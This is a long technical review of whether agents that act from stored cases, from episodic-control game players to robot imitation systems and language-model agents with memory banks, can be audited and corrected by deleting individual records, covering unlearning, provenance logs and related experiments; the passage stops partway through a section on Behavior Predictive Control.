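# Can agents that act from stored cases be audited and corrected by deleting those cases?

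## Agents that act from stored cases

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and responds with actions, such as a motor command, a move in a game or a call to a piece of software. Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Some agents also keep records of past situations and use them when choosing an action. Each record, called a stored case, contains one past situation and either the action taken in it or the outcome that followed. The agent can retrieve a stored case, and an overseer can delete it individually. All the cases an agent can retrieve make up its memory bank. A memory-based policy is a rule that uses the memory bank to choose actions.

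Acting from stored cases is an older idea than today's agents, and comes from a classic line of AI research called case-based reasoning. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) lists its four steps: retrieving similar past cases, reusing their solutions, revising them to fit the new problem, and retaining the new experience. Interest in the safety of this approach is more recent. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that the agent should not be able to edit them. He adds that an agent's own history is the easiest kind of information to keep from it because, unlike general facts about the world, that history isn't available on the internet. On this view, an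 overseer could trace a bad decision to particular records and delete them. Whether that works depends on what else the agent uses when it acts.

### A robot at a doorway

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building could act from stored cases. Each time it reached a doorway, it would store a case containing the camera image, the movement it made, and whether it got through. At a new doorway, it would find the most similar stored cases and do what worked in them.

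To find the recorded doorways most like the current one, the robot converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar situations get similar lists. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each doorway becomes a point, and the search returns the recorded points nearest to the current one. Comparing images pixel by pixel would work poorly here, because a change in the light alters nearly every pixel while a different door handle alters only a few.

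Agents use different kinds of encoder to compute embeddings. *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ramani, 2019) describes a method that shrinks the observation by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, with no learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021), a robot that opens cabinet doors uses an encoder trained first on general photographs and then on the same demonstration frames that the robot later searches. *Robota-Embed* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the instruction, the camera image and the robot's current motion into one embedding, since reaching toward a bowl and withdrawing from it can involve the same objects and the same instruction. Deleting a frame from the memory bank doesn't change the encoder's weights, so an encoder trained on that frame still holds information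 from it, while a random matrix never held any.

In Pari and colleagues' method, the robot averages the actions from several of its nearest cases rather than copying the closest one. A case at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d), so closer cases count for more. Suppose the robot retrieves three cases of crossing a doorway, at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, with speeds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 meters per second. The cases get about 47, 35 and 17 percent of the weight, so the robot sets off at 0.42 meters per second, a result anyone can reproduce from the three records.

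Episodic control, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), instead uses retrieved cases to estimate the value of each action. It bases the estimate on the recorded return, or total reward, that followed the action in similar past situations. The robot would look up how well pushing, waiting and turning back had each gone at similar doorways, then take the action with the highest estimate.

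### From pure lookup to language models

Agents that act from stored cases differ in how much they rely on the memory bank. Some rely on it entirely to choose actions. *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, Retrieve and Play, which searches a few expert demonstrations for the recorded state closest to the current one and takes the action recorded there. Any network it uses is a standard image encoder trained on ordinary photographs, which does not choose the action. Everything the agent has about how to act is in the memory bank, so it cannot act if the bank is empty.

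REGENT, the main system in the same work, falls in the middle of the scale. It adds a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which Sridhar and colleagues trained on many games and simulated robot tasks. The network takes in the current state and the 19 nearest recorded cases and proposes an action, which the system blends with the action copied from the closest case. The copied action's share of the blend is exp(−10d), where d is the distance to the closest case and runs from 0 to 1. This share is 100 percent at an exact match, 37 percent at a distance of 0.1, and 5 percent at 0.3. Even at 0.3, the memory bank still affects the action because the retrieved cases are among the network's inputs, but how the network uses them depends on its weights. Those weights hold a general skill of acting from examples and any habits left by the training tasks, while the bank holds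 the demonstrations for the current task. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) applies a similar division to a physical robot. The robot's policy is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, and is guided by retrieved recordings of human hands.

At the far end, a large language model does the choosing and the cases are examples in its prompt. The agent in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) embeds the current task, finds the nearest past trajectories (step-by-step records of whole attempts) and inserts them as text. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, give such an agent a formal description. A case c is a state, the action taken and the reward received, and the probability that the agent takes action a in state s with memory bank M is

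π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over all cases in the bank. Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model, shown that case, chooses action a. Deleting a case removes one term from the sum and shares its retrieval probability among the cases that remain. It does not touch p. Everything the model absorbed in training about doors, parcels and offices is still there, and with an empty bank the model would still produce some plan for getting through. What a model can do or recall from its trained weights alone, with nothing retrieved, is its parametric knowledge.

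Even when the language model is frozen, both the memory bank and the retrieval rule can learn. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' agent, a small network learns from outcomes which cases are worth retrieving, so experience also changes weights outside the language model. Liu and colleagues connect a frozen GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to a growing bank of robot recordings. Feedback from earlier attempts adjusts how the system retrieves cases, how often it refreshes them and how much history it keeps.

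Surveys of the field make the same distinction between records and weights in different terms. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts token-level memory, made of discrete units that people can inspect and edit, with parametric memory, which is spread through a model's weights. It also separates agent memory from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model consults a library of documents. That library is typically fixed and comes from elsewhere, while an agent's memory is built from its own actions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that most deployed agents rely mainly on inspectable stores, because memory held in weights is hard to audit or delete from and expensive to update.

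### Two claims in the word "auditable"

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the property that lets people determine whether a system complied with the rules and who is responsible if it did not. Applied to stored cases, the word covers two claims that are easily confused. Suppose the robot shoves a glass door and cracks it. The visibility claim is that an overseer can list the cases the robot retrieved at that moment. The causal claim is that those cases produced the shove, so without them the robot would have done something else.

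Seeing which stored cases led to an action depends largely on logs made at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that without a recorded chain of provenance, an auditor can inspect only the memory's current contents and must guess which record lay behind a past action. A provenance graph is a fuller log that shows which items the agent used to produce which later items. With one, an overseer could trace the case of a sticking door to a summary about the third floor, then to a route plan, and then to the shove. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls for such links on every memory item, from its origin through its updates and retrievals to its later influence.

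*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) states that its lineage records document what an agent was exposed to but do not show that a memory caused a particular action or error. The gap between exposure and causation is small for a pure-lookup agent, which calculates its action only from the retrieved cases. But a language model can have a case in its prompt and act exactly as it would have without it.

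The direct test of whether a stored case led to an action is counterfactual removal, which means rerunning the decision without that case to see whether the action changes. But if two nearly identical cases both record a successful shove, removing either one may change nothing, even though the two together account for the action. Language models also choose partly at random, so a single rerun can differ by chance. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that auditors may also ask different questions, such as which policy an action rested on or where a single value in it came from.

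### Three claims in the word "editable"

Record deletion means removing a stored case from the memory bank and changing nothing else. At a minimum, this stops later searches from returning the case. An overseer usually also hopes that the behavior changes and the robot stops shoving glass doors. The most demanding claim is that the robot now behaves as it would have if it had never encountered the case, which is called exact deletion. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent definition for trained models, in which a deletion is exact if it produces the same model as retraining without the data or, where training involves chance, the same distribution of models.

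Deleting a case can change an agent's behavior without making it match that of an agent never exposed to the case, and it can produce that match without changing the behavior. Suppose the overseer of the robot that set off at 0.42 meters per second finds this too fast and deletes the case with the speed of 0.8. The search still returns three neighbors, so the next nearest case moves up. If that case is a recording of the same doorway from the following day, at distance 1.3 and again at 0.8 meters per second, the new average is 0.42. The robot now does what it would have done had it never recorded the first crossing, but its speed is unchanged to two decimal places. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for trained models in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They call removing the influence of specific examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning"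 for removing the whole behavior those examples represent. Even perfect untraining can leave a behavior intact if other examples also produce it.

In the opposite case, the behavior changes but does not match that of a never-exposed robot. Before the deletion, the robot may have written a note that doors on the third floor stick, or worked out a route that avoids them. Both are derived state, which is anything the agent produced from a case, including summaries, plans, later records and cached computations. After record deletion, the robot might stop shoving but still take a detour that a never-exposed robot would not.

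Testing for a match therefore requires a never-exposed control, a matched agent that never received the deleted record. Even if the two agents match on every trial, the data may remain inside the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a network's outputs can rule this out, because one can always construct a network with identical outputs whose hidden layers still carry the information, connected to the output by weights of zero. How much this matters depends on the reason for the deletion. A person who asks a company to erase a recording of their office wants the agent to be as it would have been without the recording. The manager with the cracked door mainly needs the shoving to stop, and exact deletion may not be enough to stop it.

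### Why trained weights offer no single item to delete

Suppose the robot's maker trains a network on all the doorway recordings and then discards them. Training takes small random batches of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The glass door's recording contributes a small change to weights across the whole network, and no weight belongs to that recording alone. Subtracting that change later would not remove the recording's influence. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates, so every update after the glass door's would have been different without it. Researchers also lack an efficient way to measure how one example affected the final weights of a large network. The dependable remedies are to retrain from scratch without the example, or to resume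 training from a copy of the weights saved before the example was used.

Some fitted models avoid this difficulty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a linear model built on features that its designers fixed before seeing any data. The data enter the fit only through sums, so an engineer can subtract one example's share, solve the equations again and get exactly the model that fitting without that example would produce. Deleting from a memory bank is simpler still, because removing one record leaves the others unchanged. In ordinary neural network training, the contributions of individual examples can't be separated in this way.

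For language models, even the standard for judging unlearning is unclear, because they are trained in several stages. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the order of these stages matters. Two models trained on the same data in a different order end up with different weights, so a procedure that uses only the examples to be forgotten cannot in general make both behave like the same retrained model. The same problem arises for an agent once its developers use stored cases to update its weights.

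### Kinds of evidence

In episodic control, one can calculate algebraically how removing a case changes a value estimate, provided that nothing else in the agent has learned from that case. Experiments with game-playing agents and robots offer evidence of how much behavior depends on the memory bank, but they swap or empty the whole bank, which is a coarser change than deleting one record. Language models that keep facts in a database allow single entries to be deleted, but they produce answers rather than actions. Other experiments change what a model retrieves and check whether its output follows the new material or the knowledge stored in its parameters.

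Three kinds of study come closer to the overseer's situation. Some try to trace an agent's action to a particular memory, some delete experiences to improve an agent, and some search summaries, plans and caches for a deleted record. Deployed assistants show how memory works in products people use, but an outside observer can seldom inspect the whole system or set up a control agent that never saw the record.

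## What deleting a case guarantees in episodic control

The formulas for two Google DeepMind agents are enough to work out on paper what deleting a case does in episodic control. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes the simpler agent. That agent is based on a neuroscience proposal that the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory, lets an animal repeat a successful sequence of actions after a single experience.

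### Model-Free Episodic Control

The agent plays a video game and sees gray-scale images of 84 by 84 pixels. A fixed random matrix reduces each image from 7,056 numbers to 64 while roughly preserving the distances between images. In a second version, a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, replaces the matrix. Blundell and colleagues trained it on a million frames of random play before the agent stored any cases.

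The agent keeps a table of up to a million entries for each action. Each entry pairs the embedding of a past state with the return that followed the action there. To estimate an action's value, the agent checks whether that action's table contains the current state exactly. If so, it uses the stored return. If not, it takes the plain average of the returns at the 11 nearest states in the table. It picks the action with the highest estimate, except in one decision out of 200, which it makes at random.

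Writing happens at the end of each episode, meaning one play of the game. The agent works backward from the last step and adds up the reward R that followed each action. A new state gets a new entry. For a state already in the table, the agent keeps whichever return is larger:

Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), R}

A stored value can rise but never fall. This suits games in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. If results vary by chance, one lucky outcome would permanently inflate the estimate, and Blundell and colleagues warn that the agent would become strongly risk-seeking. They also tried storing each return as received, but this performed worse in early experiments. When a table is full, the agent drops the least recently used entry.

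### Neural Episodic Control

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, replaced the fixed matrix with a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, that goes on learning during play. Each action again has its own table, now with up to 500,000 entries. The agent embeds the current image as h, finds the 50 nearest entries in an action's table and computes a weighted average of their values:

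Q = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ k(h, hⱼ) and k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001)

Here hᵢ is the embedding in entry i and vᵢ is its stored value. The function k, called a kernel, turns a small distance into a large number, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The 0.001 keeps the kernel finite when the match is exact. Pritzel and colleagues preferred this kernel to the more common Gaussian, which puts nearly all the weight on the closest entry even when every entry is far away.

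The agent doesn't wait for the episode to end before it writes. It adds up 100 steps of reward and estimates the rest from its own tables:

Q⁽ᴺ⁾(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γᴺ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a), with N = 100

The discount factor γ is 0.99, so later rewards count for slightly less. Reinforcement learning researchers call the last term bootstrapping, because the agent builds one estimate on another. If the table already holds exactly the same embedding, the agent moves the old value part of the way toward the new one, by a fraction α:

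Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + α(Q⁽ᴺ⁾ − Qᵢ)

The agent also has a second store, a replay buffer that holds the last 100,000 states, each with the action and its estimated value. Every 16 frames, the agent trains on 32 of these states drawn at random to shrink the gap between the tables' current estimates and the values in the buffer. This training adjusts the network's weights and also the embeddings and values in the tables.

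### The Atari results

Both teams tested their agents on Atari games, where the agents' main advantage was learning speed. On five games, Blundell and colleagues found that their agent learned faster at first than three leading deep networks of the time, though some of those networks later overtook it on *Q\*bert* and *River Raid*. Pritzel and colleagues used 57 games and scored random play as 0 percent and human performance as 100 percent. After a million frames, the median score was 16.7 percent for Neural Episodic Control and 12.8 percent for Model-Free Episodic Control, while none of the five deep networks exceeded 0.4 percent. At 10 million frames, the two episodic agents scored 54.6 and 45.4 percent, and the best deep network scored 22.4 percent. By 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play, that network led Neural Episodic Control by 89.0 percent to 83.3.

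Those comparisons are dated, but they show that lookup tables could produce competent play. They don't show the effects of deletion, because although both agents discarded entries when their tables filled up, neither team measured how removing a chosen case changed behavior. The conclusions about deletion in the rest of this discussion are inferences from the two agents' published update rules, and the numerical examples are invented.

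### The arithmetic of one deletion

Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze has an estimate of 4 for going right. For going left, it retrieves three cases. To keep the numbers simple, the kernel here is 1 divided by the squared distance, without the 0.001.

| Case | Squared distance | Kernel | Share of weight | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 10 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 29% | 2 |
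| C | 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 1 |

The estimate for left is (10 × 10 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 17 = 112 / 17, or about 6.6, so the agent goes left. Case A contributes 100 of the 112 points in the weighted sum, or 89 percent. Without case A, the estimate is 12 / 7, or about 1.7, and the agent goes right. This counterfactual removal can be done by hand, without rerunning the game.

For any case with weight w and value v, deletion changes the estimate from Q to

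Q − w(v − Q) / (1 − w)

The effect of deleting a case on the estimate grows with the case's weight and with the distance between its value and the average. Deleting a case whose value equals the average leaves the estimate unchanged, even if the case has a large weight. Deleting a record of a poor outcome raises the action's estimated value. Without case B, for example, the estimate for left rises from 6.6 to 8.5. An overseer who removes a failure from the bank may therefore make the agent more likely to repeat it.

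The formula also shows why case A's 89 percent share of the weighted sum is a poor measure of responsibility. If the game awarded 10 extra points on every route, all the stored values would rise by 10 and that share would fall to 71 percent. Yet deleting case A would still lower the estimate by 4.9 points, and the agent would make the same choices. An auditor should report the change in the estimate and the margin over the next-best action.

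If the agent always retrieves three cases, deleting case A brings in a fourth, as happened with the delivery robot. If the fourth case lies at a squared distance of 0.8, its value would have to exceed 16.8 to bring left back above right. Under this kernel, a replacement rarely matters unless it is close.

Suppose the bank also contains case A2, recorded on another visit to the same fork, at a squared distance of 0.11 and with a value of 9. If the agent retrieves all four cases, the estimate for left is 7.4. Deleting only A lowers it to 5.8, and deleting only A2 lowers it to 6.6. Both estimates are well above 4, so the agent still goes left. Its choice changes only if both cases are deleted.

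In Model-Free Episodic Control, the effect of deleting a case depends on whether the current state has an exact match in memory. If it does, the matching entry alone determines the value estimate, and deleting it makes the agent use the average of 11 neighbors instead. When there is no match, the agent already uses that average, so deleting a neighbor shifts the estimate by one eleventh of the difference between its value and its replacement's. Blundell and colleagues found exact matches for about 60 percent of state-action pairs in *Q\*bert*, 10 percent in *Frostbite*, and under 0.1 percent in three-dimensional mazes. One deletion could therefore often change a decision in *Q\*bert* but would seldom do so in the mazes, where the agent averaged 50 neighbors. The same arithmetic applies to robot policies that blend demonstrations, with recorded movements in place of returns.

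### How neighbors stand in for missing cases

An experiment on forgetting shows how much the embedding matters to this substitution. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* (Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards, 2022) tested simulated agents that searched for a reward in four grid mazes of 20 by 20 squares. Each agent acted on the returns stored for the one state in its memory bank closest to its current state. The number of entries in the bank was capped at a percentage of the number of squares in the maze. Once the bank was full, each new entry overwrote the one that had gone longest without an update. Some agents used embeddings that placed neighboring squares close together, while others used arbitrary codes whose distances from one another were unrelated to the squares' positions.

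The kind of embedding made no difference when memory had room for every square. Agents with arbitrary embeddings got worse under a cap, and at 25 percent capacity they did little better than a random walk. Agents with spatial embeddings did slightly better under a moderate cap than at full capacity, with the best results in most mazes at 60 to 70 percent. When the closest entry was missing, these agents retrieved one from a nearby square, which usually pointed the same way. The choice of entries to drop also mattered. Performance fell with both kinds of embedding when the researchers overwrote entries at random, apparently because this removed squares near the reward and at narrow passages.

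The agents kept adding cases to their banks during the experiment, so it measures continual loss rather than the removal of one selected case from a finished bank. Still, it shows a problem with correcting an agent by deleting cases. An embedding that groups similar situations helps the agent act competently in situations it has never seen, but it also lets the agent use similar cases in place of a deleted one. To change the behavior, the overseer may have to delete every case within some distance of the bad one, including accurate records.

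### When record deletion is also exact deletion

Suppose an agent's designers fix its encoder in advance, fill its bank from a finished set of recordings, and store every return as a separate case with the rewards actually received. Deleting a case's record is then exact deletion, because it leaves the bank that would have existed without the case. Every later lookup gives the same result as in a control agent that was never exposed to the case, provided the two banks have the same search index and the two agents face the same situations.

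The two DeepMind agents depart from this ideal in four ways, each of which lets a case's influence escape the table.

| Route of escape | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on the case | No | Yes | Original images and retraining |
| Values bootstrapped from other entries | No | Yes | A log of states and rewards |
| Returns discarded or merged on writing | Yes | Yes | Every return, kept separately |
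| Later experience that depended on the case | Yes | Yes | Fresh play from that point on |

Model-Free Episodic Control uses two kinds of encoder, a random matrix and a variational autoencoder. The random matrix isn't trained, so it retains nothing from a deleted case. The autoencoder learned only from frames of random play that preceded the first stored case, so it could hold information about a similar-looking scene but not about the case itself.

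Neural Episodic Control is different because its network trains on the same experience that fills its tables. Deleting case A from the table leaves a copy of the experience in the replay buffer, and that copy does more damage after the deletion than before. While A is in the table, the estimate at A's position and the value in the buffer are both close to 10, so training has little to correct. Once A is gone, its neighbors yield a much lower estimate there, and each time training draws the copy, it pushes their values up toward the deleted one. This continues until newer states displace the copy, which takes a little under two hours of play if the agent stores one state for each action.

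An overseer can prevent that by deleting the case from both stores at once. Correcting the weights is harder. Someone would have to retrain the network without the case and then compute new embeddings for all the remaining entries. That requires the original images, but the tables contain only embeddings, and the buffer has images for only the most recent states. Blundell and colleagues put the storage needed to keep every image in their own experiments at more than 300 gigabytes, which is one reason they stored embeddings instead.

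**Bootstrapped values.** Model-Free Episodic Control stores only rewards that the agent received, so no entry's value is calculated from another entry. In Neural Episodic Control, an entry written 100 steps before the fork includes the best estimate at the fork, multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With case A in the table, this adds 0.37 × 6.6, or 2.4, to the earlier entry. Without A, the best option would have been to go right, and this would have added 0.37 × 4, or 1.5. The excess of 0.9 stays in the earlier entry after A is deleted, and entries written another 100 steps back can include a little over a third of it.

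Further play can gradually remove the error, but only at states the agent visits again. The direct repair is to go through the log in its original order and recompute every value without A. This requires a record of the rewards and of the states at which the agent consulted its tables, and the tables contain neither.

Model-Free Episodic Control stores only the highest return for each action in each state. Suppose the agent has taken the same action in exactly the same state three times, with returns of 7, 4 and 10. The table contains a single entry with the value 10. If the 10 came from a glitch in the game, the overseer will want the agent to act as if that visit had never happened, which would require an entry of 7. But the 7 has already been discarded. Deleting the entry removes all three visits, and the agent then estimates the action's value from neighboring states. The visit that returned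 4 needs no correction, since the entry would be 10 with or without it.

Neural Episodic Control merges the values from repeat visits into one entry instead of keeping the best. With α at one half, visits with values of 7, 4 and 10, in that order, produce an entry of 7.75. Without the third visit, the entry would be 5.5. The result depends on the order of the visits, so the overseer cannot subtract one of them without a list of the others. Both problems disappear if the designers keep every return and compute the maximum or the average when the agent needs it, although this requires a larger table.

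If the table is full, storing a case may also evict an older one that an agent never exposed to the new case would still have. Deleting the new case does not restore the older one, so the designers would need an archive of evicted entries too.

A deleted case can still influence the agent through later experience, the only route that bookkeeping inside the table cannot close. Case A made left look attractive, so the agent went left, and everything it recorded there depends on A. In Model-Free Episodic Control with a discount factor of 1, a prize found on the left also raises the return for every earlier step of that episode, so even entries from before the fork depend on A. The agent acts at random only once in 200 decisions, so its tables shape nearly all the experience it gathers.

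A provenance graph could identify the later cases that followed from a decision in which the agent retrieved A. Deleting all of them would remove too much, since an agent that never had A might still have gone left and recorded many of the same things. Deleting them also wouldn't add what that agent would have learned if it had gone right.

### What exact deletion costs a learning agent

Formal work on this problem is recent. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that research on deletion in reinforcement learning has mostly tried to remove whole environments, with little attention to single records. It starts with the simple case of a learner that must pick the best of several options from a fixed dataset. The learner gathers no further data, so the problem of later experience doesn't arise.

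*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) covers learners that do gather data. Its example is a shopping site that recommends products to one visitor after another. Each visitor's choices depend on what the site recommended, which depends on earlier visitors. When one visitor asks for deletion, Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the whole sequence of policies and stored statistics to have the same probability distribution as if a neutral dummy visitor had come instead.

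The simple way to meet this standard is to relearn everything with the dummy in place, but their method usually avoids that. The learner keeps running totals of how often each state, action and transition occurred and what reward followed, and it adds random noise to those totals. On a deletion request, it replaces the visitor's contribution with the dummy's and runs a randomized check on whether the old noisy totals can be treated as a fair draw from the new distribution. If they pass, every later policy can stay as it is; otherwise, the learner must relearn from that point on. Adding more noise makes failures rarer but somewhat reduces the reward the learner earns during learning.

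The guarantee covers only problems with few enough distinct states to count. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open how to achieve it when there are too many and the learner has to generalize, as both DeepMind agents do. The definition also treats a visitor as a set of responses to every possible series of recommendations, because relearning may involve recommendations the site never made. A game simulator can provide the missing responses, but a log of real visitors contains only their reactions to what they were shown. Outside a simulator, even full retraining would therefore need a model of how people would have reacted to other recommendations.

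### What recent episodic control does differently

Newer systems keep the tables but add language models, which removes some of these routes and creates others. In *Agentic Episodic Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes each state in words, and a text encoder turns the description into an embedding. The encoder's weights are fixed, so no stored case can alter it. The agent retrieves only one neighbor, so deleting that case completely replaces the recorded advice. But the table still applies the maximum rule, in a stricter form. For each state, it keeps only the best action so far and its return, and discards the other actions. The agent also consults the table only when a language model judges the state to be critical. At other times, a language model chooses the action using a map of the rooms and objects seen so far. That map is derived state, and deleting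 a case from the table doesn't update it.

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a learned score to each stored experience. The system first finds experiences similar to the current task, then favors those with high scores and places them in the prompt of a frozen language model. After the attempt, it moves the scores of all the experiences in the prompt toward the reward. Deleting an experience also deletes its score. Under the published rule, however, other experiences that appeared in a prompt with it keep the score changes from those attempts. The system also stores a summary of each attempt as a new experience, and these summaries remain after the deletion.

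Other designs also train networks on their stored cases. The system in *Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) stores the last moments before a simulated robot falls or crashes, and steers later actions away from anything similar. Its encoder and a network that predicts risk both learn from these stored failures, so the robot could keep avoiding a movement after its overseer had deleted every record of the fall it led to.

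*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much can move from a table into weights. Its agent combines the 2016 maximum rule with the 2017 distance kernel, over embeddings from a fixed text encoder. A language model proposes a few actions, and the agent uses the table to help choose among them. In a small cooking game with about 1,000 possible state-action pairs, a table limited to 200 entries did about as well as one that held all the pairs, which is further evidence that many cases are redundant.

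Yan and colleagues also periodically fine-tuned the language model on the contents of the table, giving more weight to actions with high returns. They then tested the fine-tuned model with and without the table on household tasks in a text-based simulator. On tasks seen in training, the original language model scored 0.1 out of 1. The fine-tuned model scored 0.85 without the table and between 0.95 and 1.00 with it. On unseen tasks, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.59. The researchers withheld the whole table rather than deleting single cases, so the figures don't measure how much any one case contributed. But they show that after about six rounds of fine-tuning, an overseer could empty the table and the agent would keep most of its learned skill.

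## Experiments with game-playing and robot agents

In episodic control, a short formula turns retrieved returns into a value estimate, so anyone can calculate how deleting a case would change that estimate. Many later agents instead pass the retrieved cases to a trained network, or train some of their components on the whole memory bank. Finding out how closely these agents' behavior follows their stored cases requires experiments. Researchers have added cases to these agents' memory banks, shrunk the banks, and fed the agents irrelevant cases, but they have rarely deleted a chosen case and measured the result.

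### A Go player with a replaceable memory

Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a memory bank to an agent that plays 9×9 Go. Their experiments changed the bank without changing the weights, as record deletion does, though the agent's strength is now only of historical interest. The researchers kept 15 percent of the positions, or about 50 million, from about 3.5 million games that a strong program had played against itself. Each stored case contains a position, the next ten moves, the final board and the winner.

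The agent uses two networks. The first learned to predict moves and winners from the same games, and 512 numbers computed from its inner layers serve as the embedding of a position. The second receives the current position and its nearest stored cases (ten in many of the tests), and predicts the next move and the winner. A single stone can reverse the outcome of a Go position, so even a close match may mislead. Humphreys and colleagues therefore let the second network learn how to use the cases instead of prescribing a formula. Before each move, the agent also runs a tree search, which uses the network's predictions to explore 200 possible continuations. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design with its inputs for retrieved cases set to zero.

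One experiment varied the size of the bank after training. The second network, which had trained with access to half the bank, made better predictions when it could search the whole bank. With only 1 percent of the bank, it made worse predictions than the comparison network, which had never retrieved anything. A network that has learned to rely on close matches can apparently do worse with poor matches than a network that has no matches at all. An overseer who deleted most of an agent's bank would therefore not end up with the agent that would have existed without a memory.

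Humphreys and colleagues also tested adding cases. When the agent played Pachi, an open-source Go program, the positions in those games were less similar to the stored ones than positions from the original collection were. The researchers added about 600,000 positions from earlier games between their agents and Pachi, which made the bank about 1 percent larger. The agent's win rate against Pachi rose without further training. Searching only the Pachi games worked less well than searching the combined bank.

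This is good evidence that changing only the records can change how an agent plays. But the added positions are the easiest records to delete, because neither network had trained on them. Removing them and restoring the old search index would bring back exactly the previous agent. The original 50 million positions came from the games on which both networks trained, so deleting one would leave in place any effect it had on the networks' weights. Each original game supplied about 14 stored positions on average, and Humphreys and colleagues did not test the effect of deleting a group that small.

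Humphreys and colleagues did find a sign that the network's weights held some of the skill. When they replaced the nearest cases with random ones, an agent that played the network's preferred move without searching ahead did worse than the comparison network. An agent using tree search also got weaker, but it still played better than the comparison network with the same search. They take this to mean that the network had absorbed some information from its retrieved cases during training. Their training method probably encouraged that, because it sometimes swapped in irrelevant cases to make the network robust to bad matches. The experiment can't show whether the weights had absorbed general lessons about Go or details of particular games, and only the details matter to an overseer who wants to remove one game.

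In *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to form search queries while the agent learned to act, so training shaped both what the agent retrieved and how it used it. Humphreys and colleagues had fixed their embedding before they trained the main network. Retrieval made agents learn faster and score higher on Atari games, where they searched their own past play, and on three sets of simulated tasks, where they searched other agents' records.

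Two features of the design would complicate an audit. The agent searches a random sample of the bank, so whether a particular case is available depends partly on chance. It also stores what it retrieves in memory slots that last until the end of the episode. Those slots are derived state, so a case deleted mid-episode could still affect the agent's actions through them.

### A cabinet-opening robot and its encoder

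Robots that imitate demonstrations offer a simpler setting, since people supply the records and the robot adds none of its own. The cabinet-opening robot built by Pari and colleagues stored 71 demonstrations and averaged the movements from its nearest recorded frames. It opened the door in 80 percent of 30 attempts. A network trained to predict movements from the same embeddings succeeded in 53 percent, and one trained to predict them directly from images never succeeded.

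The robot's success depended on its encoder as well as its bank of demonstrations. Pari and colleagues also ran the robot with an encoder trained only on general photographs, without the additional training on demonstration frames. The robot still acted on its nearest neighbors in the same bank, but it grasped the handle in only 20 percent of attempts and never opened the door. With the additional training, it opened the door in 80 percent of attempts.

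That training used the images without the recorded movements, so the encoder's weights contain no instructions to pull or push. The weights determine which views count as similar, and deleting a demonstration would not change them. Pari and colleagues point out that adding demonstrations to their system is easy, but adapting its encoder to a very different scene is hard. They did not test removing demonstrations.

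### Behavior Predictive Control

Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, make a more direct case for correcting robots through their records. Behavior cloning teaches a robot to imitate demonstrations, usually by training a network on them. The researchers object that deleting a bad demonstration does not change a trained network until someone updates its weights. Their method, Behavior Predictive Control, keeps the demonstrations and calculates each movement from them while the robot runs. They say this lets people trace an action to its source data and revise the robot's behavior by editing that data.

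The method cuts every demonstration into overlapping windows, which serve as the stored cases. In the simulated tests, most windows cover 20 steps. The first ten are a history of what the robot observed and did, and the last ten are the actions that followed. The robot chooses its next action in three stages, starting from its own recent history.

**Retrieval.** Two histories can differ in many ways that don't matter to the task, such as the lighting. The method therefore uses the whole bank to fit a linear formula that predicts the coming actions from a history. It treats two histories as close if the formula predicts similar actions for both. A second version, which Adang and colleagues used in simulation and on a drone, fits its measure of closeness by comparing the actions that followed each history.

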